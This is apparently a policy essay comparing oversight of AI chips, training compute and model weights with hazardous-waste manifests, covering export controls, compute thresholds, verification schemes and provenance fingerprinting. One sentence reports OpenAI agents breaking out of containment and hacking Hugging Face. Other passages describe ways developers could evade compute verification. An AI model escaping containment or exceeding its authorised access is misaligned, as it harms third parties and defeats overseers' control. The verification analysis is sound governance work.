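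Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed to attach three export-control bills. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably one of the other two, but as of December 4 negotiators had not published the final text and could still change the wording on inspections and deadlines.

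### Whether location checks are feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's cosponsors, gave a very different account of Nvidia's position that November. He said that Nvidia's representatives responded to the proposal in technical discussions by saying "yeah, of course we can do this", but that they never put it in writing. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about this. Foster has an interest in making the bill look practical, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation.

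Foster's account became more believable less than three weeks after the interview, when Nvidia required foreign neoclouds to use software that checks locations partly by measuring communication delay. It is now hard to argue that the basic technique is infeasible.

But Foster and the industry association may be talking about different things. A tool that locates chips for a cooperative customer can be fairly easy to build. It is much harder to build one that still works when the customer owns the building, has years of physical access and stands to make millions of dollars by defeating it. No one has tested the ping method against that kind of opponent at scale, so it is still fair to call it "untested", even if "infeasible" goes too far.

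Foster intends to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. A chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. This would move from tracking chips to controlling them, and it would give critics a better argument than they have now, because a chip that cannot connect without a licence contains something close to the "kill switch" that Nvidia has warned about.

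The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks involve no such feature. It says the software would confirm a chip's approximate region but wouldn't reveal what models the chip was training or what data it was processing. Data centre operators already monitor each chip's power use and temperature, which is more intrusive. This is a good answer to the privacy objection to pings. It is less likely to satisfy a foreign government that already suspects American chips of containing backdoors, because that government would have to trust signed American firmware to do only what its makers claim.

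Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a more basic objection. It doubts that real-time tracking can work at scale when chips sit inside servers in complicated, often opaque facilities, though Fleet Intelligence has partly addressed this concern. It also points out that location reveals little about who is using a chip. Of two chips in Singapore, one might host an American firm's cloud services while a middleman linked to China uses the other to train models.

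IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes checks on where a chip is, on who has acquired or gained access to it, and on what that user is doing with it. Inspections and pings mostly check location. A cloud company can keep all 8,000 of its chips in the right building, answer every ping within 5 milliseconds, and still rent the whole cluster over the internet to a company that could not have bought it.

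## Training runs: a quantity that is reported, not a thing that is shipped

A regulator who wants to know what that tenant did with 8,000 rented chips needs a record of the training run, but a manifest is poorly suited to recording one. When the Ohio factory ships its drums, the driver and the incinerator operator each sign for them. A developer that trains a model in its own data centre transfers nothing to another company. The chips stay in their racks, and after a few months the developer has a new file in its storage. No other company has to return a signed copy, so a missing copy can't trigger an exception report.

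### Counting the operations

Training compute is the speed of the chips multiplied by the time they run. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for 90 days. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, puts the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data or for each other, so assume they average 40 percent of that speed. A day has 86,400 seconds, which gives:

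10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

That is three times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and about a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law. The run would pass the EU threshold on its 29th day but would have to continue for more than nine months to pass California's.

The developer can check this figure by calculating it from the size of the model and its training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 300 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore also needs about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Comparing the two figures is a bit like comparing two copies of a manifest, except that the same company supplies both, so the check would reveal careless errors but not deliberate misreporting.

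Honestly reported totals can also differ. At 30 percent utilisation, the run comes to 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and at 50 percent it comes to 3.9 × 10²⁵. The number format matters more. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, so the same chips could perform 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations in the same 90 days, though each would be less precise. California's law counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines accept estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent, compared with the 10 percent tolerance for a tanker of solvent.

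### What belongs in the total

Developers keep working on a model after the main run, and they do a lot of work before it. The figures below are illustrative.

| Work | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Generating synthetic training data with another model | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.1 × 10²⁵ |
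| Failed runs and experiments | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 10.6 × 10²⁵ |

A developer that counts everything is over 10²⁶. One that counts only the main run is nowhere near it.

California's law includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes in a model's compute total. The EU's AI Act also mentions synthetic data. Both totals cover the compute that goes into a particular model, so a failed run whose weights the developer deletes would normally be left out. That makes sense if compute is a stand-in for what one model can do, but less so if a government wants to know who can build such models, because developers learn from failed runs.

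The case for counting later training is strong. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* argues that reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems step by step, adds far more capability per operation than pre-training, the long first stage on general text. For OpenAI's o1 model, reasoning training probably used less than 10 percent as much compute as the pre-training of GPT-4o, so it would have added little to a raw compute total. At the time, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months.

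Someone other than the original developer may also fine-tune a model. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned model if the fine-tuning exceeded a set amount of compute and cost over $10 million at cloud prices. The developer would have assessed that cost itself. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 million buys 5 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10²⁴ operations at 40 percent utilisation. If prices halve, it buys twice as many.

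### Who has to report now

| Rule | Threshold | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it | Duties began in August 2025. The Act set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's power to impose fines |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report safety incidents | In force since January 1, 2026, with some provisions from 2027 |
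| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the Commerce Department about planned and current runs | President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 |

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

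Of the rules still in force, the EU's comes closest to requiring a declaration of training compute. Developers must notify the Commission and record the compute in their technical documentation. California's *SB 53* uses compute to decide which developers have duties but doesn't require them to report the figure. According to the National Law Review, developers above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report and report safety incidents within 15 days, or sooner in an emergency. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their risk assessments.

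Legislators narrowed the bill to reduce opposition. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, they removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions by regulation.

SB 53's incident rules also have a reporting threshold. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, but the state said the incident didn't meet that threshold.

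The revoked American order would have given the government more to compare, because it covered computing clusters as well as training runs. It applied to clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. An inspector can visit a cluster after the run is over. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but hadn't finished the rule when Trump revoked the order.

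#### Registering models

The EU's Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, its term for the most capable general-purpose models. This list is a basic model registry, similar to the one Hadfield recommends. A registry could be more useful if it numbered each model, as the manifest numbers each shipment. The developer would give that number to every cloud company that supplied chips for the run, and anyone who built on the model would cite it when registering the new version.

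Giving each training run a single number would supply the link between records that EPA never required for mixed loads in a tanker. If a developer split one large run among three cloud companies, the three records would share a number, and the registry could add them up. A dishonest developer could use three different numbers, much as a chip smuggler could split an order among shell companies.

### The developer as a waste generator

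Like a waste generator, a developer determines for itself whether it is large enough for the rules to apply. The National Law Review advises companies to do their own "threshold analysis" under SB 53. If a developer calculates a total of 9 × 10²⁵ operations, it has no frontier model to report, and nobody else has a figure to check that against.

A developer would find it much harder to go unnoticed than the car repair shops in GAO's sample did. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $139 million. A chip registry would show who had that many. So the main danger is that a company already known to regulators understates a run.

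SB 53's revenue threshold exempts a start-up from the heavier duties even if it has raised enough money to train a leading model. Developers could also try to avoid duties by dividing a long run into shorter ones, each starting from the previous run's weights. California's definition adds later training to the original total, but the regulator would still have to find out that the runs belonged together.

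Training a model in a company's own data centre is like treating hazardous waste on site. The manifest never covered on-site treatment, but RCRA requires a permit for it, whereas none of the laws in the table requires permission to train. The closest thing to a generator's signed certification was in a draft of California's SB 1047, which would have required a senior technical officer to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury.

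### When leading models fall below the threshold

A kilogram of spent solvent is no more toxic than it was in 1980, but a training operation now yields much more capability than it did a few years ago. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026). Outside estimates had typically been too high.

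A model below 10²⁶ operations isn't a frontier model under SB 53, so the law doesn't require a transparency report for it. Anthropic would still have duties as a company if it had trained even one model above that threshold, and Kaplan's "most" doesn't rule that out. The EU's lower threshold probably covers more of these models, though Kaplan didn't say how far below 10²⁶ each one was. The Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold if its capabilities justify it.

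In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the figure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, and noted that Anthropic had confirmed that it included reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that how bad the news is depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. He suspected that Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models had used more than 10²⁶. Nesov is right that a threshold can miss many good models and still catch the most worrying ones, but the margin by which those models exceed the threshold shrinks quickly.

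*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and about 3 × 10²⁴ in two, falling below even the EU's threshold after roughly 15 months. The newest models may use more compute and stay above the threshold, but developers with no duty to report would be able to train models with the previous year's most dangerous capabilities.

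Nesov's estimates also show how little outsiders can tell about a run. Nesov had guessed that one group of Claude Opus models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, then halved the estimate of the computing power behind them after Kaplan's article. A waste inspector with a scale can measure a shipment much more accurately. Kaplan's figures come from the developer and could be wrong too, but Anthropic had no legal duty to publish them.

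OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set shared limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A limit based on loss would account for improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations misses. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but pointed out that pre-training loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Developers also measure loss themselves, as they do the number of operations.

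### Looking for a second signature

#### Cloud companies

A developer that rents its chips does have a counterparty, the cloud company. In the example, that company would bill the developer for 21.6 million chip-hours (10,000 chips for 2,160 hours). In that time, the chips could do at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit arithmetic. The bill alone would therefore prove that the run on those chips stayed below 10²⁶ operations, without anyone looking at the developer's code or data. With 8-bit arithmetic, the maximum doubles to 1.6 × 10²⁶, so the bill could not rule out a run above 10²⁶.

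Chip-hours are a better quantity to sign for than operations because the cloud company already counts them and has a commercial reason not to undercount. The draft of SB 1047 would have gone in this direction by requiring operators of computing clusters to have procedures for customers who used large amounts of compute.

But cloud companies aren't always independent of the developers they serve. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic. Google also trains its own models on its own chips, so those runs produce no rental bill. Cloud records would work best for developers without their own data centres, and they would miss some of the largest runs.

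#### Power records

Electricity companies have records of power use even when the developer owns the building. If each chip in the example uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run draws 14 megawatts and uses about 30 gigawatt-hours over 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations on the same chips at the same utilisation would use about 97 gigawatt-hours, so a developer that did this run but reported the smaller one would have trouble explaining its electricity bill.

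But a meter can't show what the chips were doing. Answering customers' questions also uses electricity, and a developer could claim that it used the extra 67 gigawatt-hours for that. Power records are better at ruling out a large training run at a small site than at finding one in a busy data centre.

#### Outside auditors

California is creating a profession of independent AI auditors, which SB 53 lacked. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for mandatory independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. These are still recommendations, and safety testing wouldn't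 automatically include an audit of how much compute a training run used.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as relying on companies for evidence while giving government the power to verify their claims. They think California still needs to strengthen the organisations that do the checking. An auditor who arrives after a training run has finished can check only what the developer has kept.

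Anthropic plans to give outsiders access earlier. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that evaluators from several organisations will work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They will monitor figures such as how the company divides its compute. Their monitoring could provide a real second signature, but the arrangement is voluntary, and developers inclined to understate a training run are the least likely to agree to it.

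### Shavit's scheme

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, published the first full proposal for verifying training runs in 2023. In this scheme, the chips record what they have been doing, and inspectors compare those records with the developer's account. It has six steps:

1. Governments keep a directory of who owns each specialised AI chip, beginning at the factory.
2. Software built into each chip pauses it at random moments, on average once every ten days, and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. It then computes a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint of that copy. The developer keeps the copy, and the chip stores the hash or sends it to a trusted server.
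3. The developer saves a "training transcript" of each run, which contains the settings, the data in the order that the model saw it, and copies of the whole model from different stages. It gives the inspectors hashes of these files, so it can't quietly change them later.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
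5. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that explains it. A computer that both sides trust re-runs a few short stretches of the training and checks that the results are close to the saved copies.
6. The same computer checks the transcript against the rules, such as a limit on total compute. The inspectors learn the result without seeing the developer's data or weights.

The random timing in the second step prevents the developer from loading a harmless model just before each copy. The fifth step saves inspectors from repeating the whole run, which would take as much computation as the original.

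#### How many chips to inspect

Suppose the 10,000-chip run takes place in a fleet of 100,000 chips. A random chip has a 10 percent chance of having taken part in the run. If it did, it has about a 95 percent chance of having saved at least one copy in the past 30 days. Each inspection therefore has about a 9.5 percent chance of finding evidence of the run, and 24 inspections have about a 91 percent chance of finding it at least once.

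A more careful cheat would use fewer chips for longer. Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, even if the owner of 100,000 chips had spread the run over a year.

| Size of run | Inspections a year |
|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 24,300 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ (Google's PaLM) | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 |

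The guarantee applies to runs of at least twice the legal limit, because copies that a chip saves before the run reaches the limit don't prove a violation. A regulator can correct for this by testing for half the legal limit.

Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could find training runs of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. It looks optimistic because better algorithms reduce the size of run that matters. If that size falls sixfold, the number of inspections rises about sixfold, which would take nearly 1,400 inspectors. More chips would increase the number of inspectors further.

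#### What Shavit left unsolved

The fifth step is the weakest. Tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic mean that even an honest re-run doesn't exactly match the original, so inspectors have to accept small discrepancies. Other researchers had already shown that someone could exploit such tolerances to pass off a false transcript. Shavit left finding a secure method to future work.

Reinforcement learning makes reported training runs harder to verify. Before an ordinary run begins, a developer can commit to its data, which makes a false transcript much harder to construct. In some reinforcement learning, the model generates the data during the run, so the developer cannot commit to it in advance. Reinforcement learning was a side issue in 2023, but it is now a central part of training.

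Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and the scheme has no reliable way to distinguish that work from training. Shavit proposed exempting some chips at first, but a cheat could hide training on those chips. Older chips may lack the necessary security features. Because an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, the scheme still depends on inspectors who can recognise tampering.

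### What researchers have demonstrated since

Later work has made some progress on re-running. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested checks that use a model's tendency to memorise its training data, and caught all the attacks known from earlier research. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh removed the mismatch between different types of chip and exactly reproduced the training of a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The model in the running example is more than 2,500 times larger. These experiments support the basic idea but don't establish whether it works for a frontier model at an acceptable cost.

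In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to verify compliance, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. A country that defeated one method might still be caught by another. The researchers cautioned that some of the technology had not yet been built or stress-tested.

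*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes a system that avoids having to identify individual runs. Each AI company would log all its computing work in chip-hours, with details such as the user, the model and the type of work. The company would publish how much went to research, serving customers and other uses, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

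This is the mass balance that state officials told GAO was impractical for waste. It is more realistic for compute because the total is easy to calculate. A company with 100,000 chips has to account for 876 million chip-hours a year. To hide a training run, it would have to label the run as something else or leave chips off the list.

The obvious way to cheat is therefore to mislabel the work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose definitions that should hold up even when companies redescribe their work to get around them. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than leave real capabilities research uncounted. The simplest rule would be to count everything an AI company does, but then the company would gain nothing by moving compute to safety work.

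Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think auditors could use extra measures to limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. That may be good enough to tell whether a company has cut its capabilities research from two-thirds of its compute to a fifth. It isn't precise enough to enforce a threshold, because 6 percent of the 100,000-chip fleet's annual compute is about 53 million chip-hours, and the 90-day run used only 21.6 million.

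## Model weights: files that can be copied without going missing

A training run produces a file of model weights. Unlike the run, the file can be sent to somebody else, but sending it creates a second copy and leaves the original with the developer. A manifest may therefore suit weights less well than it first appears.

If the Ohio factory's twenty drums never reach the incinerator, the manifest reveals that they are missing. But if a thief copies a developer's model weights, the developer and every authorised recipient still have their own copies. The receipts are all accurate, and the theft triggers no exception report because every authorised copy arrived.

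The other two waste reports wouldn't reveal the theft either. The authorised copies match their manifests, so there is no discrepancy to report, and a company that has bought stolen weights won't report that they came without a manifest.

### How fast a copy can leave

A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send a one-terabyte file in about 13 minutes. Some models are larger. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, at 1.56 terabytes.

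| Connection speed | One terabyte | Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 35 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds | 2 minutes |

A waste generator has 60 days to report a missing shipment. In that time, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send a one-terabyte file of model weights more than 6,000 times.

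Counting copies doesn't solve the problem, because even honest developers have many. Suppose a developer serves a model from 8,000 chips, with 16 chips for each working copy. It has 500 working copies plus backups, and it adds or deletes copies as demand changes. An auditor who finds all 500 still doesn't know whether a 501st exists in another country. Reconciliation works for chips but fails for weights, because making an extra copy doesn't reduce the stock.

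### What a hash and a signature prove

Developers can at least identify a file exactly by its hash, the kind of short code that chips would store in Shavit's scheme. If someone changes one of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, the hash changes completely. The developer can sign the hash with a secret key. *Sentry* (2025) describes how the recipient recalculates the hash and verifies the signature to confirm that nobody altered the file on the way.

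Nvidia already signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, using a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, according to a company post cited in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026).

Signing protects the recipient from a sabotaged model, but it does little to help a regulator find stolen copies, because a stolen copy has the same hash and valid signature as the original. The signature may even help the thief, since a buyer can use it to check that the weights are genuine.

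A signature also doesn't show where a file has been. Sigstore, a widely used signing system, keeps a public log of who signed each file. But *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that if a publisher uploads the same signed file to two download sites, the signatures are identical and "the distribution path is invisible". A custody record would need a signed entry for each transfer, listing the sender, the recipient, the date and the hash. Companies could easily produce these entries, but they could also leave out any transfer they didn't want to record.

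### When the file changes

A hash stops matching as soon as anyone modifies the model, and people modify models all the time.

| Change | What happens | What links the result to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | More training adjusts the weights | Most weights stay close to their old values |
| Compression | Software rounds the weights to fewer digits or removes some of them | The remaining structure is similar |
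| Merging | Software combines the weights of two or more models | Traces of each parent |
| Distillation | A developer trains another model on the original's answers | Similar behaviour, but no copied weights |

Even saving the same weights in a different file format changes the hash. Compression is probably the most common problem for signatures, because many people run a compressed version of a model, but the developer's signature covers only the original.

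Merging models resembles mixing two generators' solvent in one tanker, where the remedy is to list the sources on the new record. Honest developers could likewise list the hashes of the parent models when registering a merged one, but a thief wouldn't.

Distillation is harder to deal with because no file leaves the original developer. The imitator sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the replies. Even a complete and accurate manifest for the weights would show no transfer. The developer's customer records might show the questions, if the developer could tell them apart from ordinary heavy use.

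### Tracing descent without a record

Researchers are trying to establish a model's ancestry from the model itself. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) defines the task as deciding whether a suspect model was derived from a particular base model, through processing such as fine-tuning or compression, or trained independently. A good fingerprint survives the processing and doesn't appear in unrelated models.

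A developer can plant a watermark for this purpose. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that watermarking requires intrusive changes during training. According to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), it may also make the model worse and can't protect a model that is already public. Fingerprinting avoids these problems by using features the model already has.

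Some fingerprints are calculated from a model's weights. *SELF* (2025) proposes one based on singular values and eigenvalues, numbers that summarise a table of weights. A thief can disguise a file by reordering the model's internal units, which alters the file but not the model's answers. This shuffles the table's rows and columns but doesn't change its singular values, so it wouldn't by itself defeat a comparison based on them. However, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* warns that long retraining or heavy pruning (cutting out parts of the model) can change the weights enough to weaken fingerprints of this kind.

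Investigators also need the suspect's weights to use such a method, and a company that sells access to a stolen model over the internet doesn't share the file. Other methods therefore compare how models behave. *Stemma* (2026) studies how a model divides possible inputs among its possible responses, and reports that related models preserve these divisions more strongly than unrelated ones.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model by internal patterns linked to refusing harmful requests. The fingerprint still worked after compression, fine-tuning and merging, but was vulnerable to attacks that break the model's safety training. This is a serious weakness for security, because someone who steals a model to misuse it has a strong reason to remove its refusals.

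#### How accurate the tests are

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model descends from another using only their outputs. The test measures how similar a suspect model's answers are to those of a possible parent, then compares that with the similarity between unrelated models. In trials on more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of those flagged were descendants, and the test found 80 to 90 percent of all descendants. The largest models tested had 4 billion parameters, about one seven-hundredth as many as Kimi K3.

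These figures understate the problem of false matches. *SELF* found that REEF, a leading earlier method, often flagged independent models as descendants. Even a low error rate can produce many false matches in a wide search. Suppose a regulator tests 100,000 public models for descendants of a leaked one, and 100 of them are descendants. A test that catches 90 percent of descendants and wrongly flags 1 percent of other models would produce 90 correct matches and 999 false ones.

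The same test is much more useful if investigators already have a suspect. If they think a particular model has a 50 percent chance of being a descendant, a match raises the probability to about 99 percent. Waste manifests were also most useful once investigators had a suspect.

### Closed weights with a few custodians

A developer that keeps its weights private may still send them to a handful of cloud companies that run the model for customers. These are large, identifiable businesses with contracts, so a manifest has somebody to hold to account. But its alarms would have to respond to someone reading or sending the file, since nothing will go missing. A simple version might look like this:

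| Event | Who signs | What triggers a report |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sends weights to a cloud host | Both companies, with the file's hash | The host has a file that matches no signed transfer |
| An employee or program asks to read the full file | The person responsible and a second employee | A read without approval |
| Data leaves the secure network | Whoever operates the network | More outbound data than approved work explains |
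| The host stops serving the model | The host, certifying that it has deleted every copy | No certificate when the contract ends |

Limiting outbound data is the closest equivalent to weighing a waste truck. If only 10 gigabytes a day can leave the network, a file the size of Kimi K3 would take 156 days to get out, which gives security staff a fair chance of noticing. Compressing the file to half its size would cut that to 78 days. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, along with a requirement for two people to authorise access to weights. Such limits don't stop an employee who can connect a portable drive, so the developer also has to control physical access.

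The deletion certificate is the weakest part of the scheme because a host can't show that it has no copy left anywhere, whereas a recycler can show an inspector a crushed chip. Encryption reduces this problem. If the developer sends encrypted weights and releases the key only to approved chips, a leftover encrypted copy is useless without the key. The developer then has to protect the key, which is a much smaller file, and any unencrypted copy in the chips' memory.

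The developer and the host would also write most of these records about themselves, and a theft would embarrass both. An administrator who steals the weights may also be able to edit the access log. Sending each log entry to an outside party immediately would make later edits detectable, though a thief could still avoid creating an entry.

### Weights licensed to named users

Some developers give weights only to people who apply for them. Google DeepMind has done this with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Academic researchers can request the weights for non-commercial work and must agree not to pass them on. A government could require similar terms for biological models that might help someone design a pathogen.

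Access logs are much less helpful when 200 universities license the weights, because the issuer doesn't run the computers that hold the copies. The issuer can instead give each university a slightly different copy. Eight yes-or-no marks are enough to distinguish 256 copies, and if one appears online, the marks show which university received it. If the leaked file is unmodified, its hash alone is enough to identify the university.

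An issuer would want many more than eight marks, because with so few, a single altered mark could point to the wrong university. Fine-tuning might erase some marks, and two licensees could compare their copies to find where they differ. The marks also can't show whether a researcher leaked the file or an outsider stole it from the university's server. They identify the institution that has to explain the leak, roughly as the last signature on a manifest does.

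Independently checking licensees would be difficult, because a university that has given the file to others can still show an inspector its own copy. The licence therefore depends mostly on choosing trustworthy recipients and being able to punish those who break its terms.

### Open weights

Custody ends when a developer publishes the weights. In early November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the download site Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, offers the 2.8-trillion-parameter model with instructions for running it.

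A manifest could record that release, with Moonshot as the sender and Hugging Face as the recipient. Hugging Face could log downloads, but the log would soon omit many people who had the file, because each person who downloaded it could share it with any number of others. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) emphasises that developers can't recall open weights and that users can bypass built-in safeguards through fine-tuning.

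Open weights can still come with conditions. In the licence Willison quotes for the earlier Kimi K2, Moonshot required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. A rule like this works without tracking copies because a product of that size is hard to hide. It wouldn't cover a small group using the model for cyberattacks.

So most of the useful decisions come before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data. This lowered its score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, but its predecessor had scored only 33 percent, so the public still received a model far more capable at hacking than the previous one.

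A record of the release would still be useful, but it would work more like an emissions report than a manifest. American factories report the toxic chemicals they release into air and water each year, but they aren't expected to trace where those chemicals go afterward. A release report for a model could state what the developer published, when, and what its safety tests had found.

#### Controlling the chips instead

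Anyone who wants to run an open model still needs chips. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious candidate, although the figures suggest that restricting it may not work well against a single user.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20 of them can hold Kimi K3. Three eight-chip servers would provide 24, which would cost $720,000 at the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster. That equals the computing power of about 760 H100s, more than thirty times what the three servers have. Chip controls can limit how many people a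 company serves with an open model, or whether it can train a better one, but they can't realistically stop a well-funded group from running one copy.

### Export controls on weights

The United States briefly had a rule aimed at model weights themselves. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of certain closed models. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the category covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and would have been the first American export control on weights. The rule also set security standards for storing weights. Developers could still publish open weights, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

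Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted at the time that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hadn't specifically addressed what would happen to the weights control. BIS removed the category on November 19, 2026, and its officials said they had never enforced the wider rule.

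If the control had survived, licences would have given the government a record of authorised transfers abroad, each with a named recipient. That record would have supplied part of a manifest for closed weights, but it would not have shown thefts. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the control would not have covered them.

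#### The order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, Khawam explains, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The models became available again on July 1.

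Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for something. It has regularly sent such letters about chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic said the government was worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards, and described the weaknesses as minor.

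The order concerned people using a model on Anthropic's computers, who saw the model's answers but never received its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this makes the order's legal basis doubtful. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export only if it involves a "release" of the technology. BIS has previously treated a release as the transfer of something like source code, and cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

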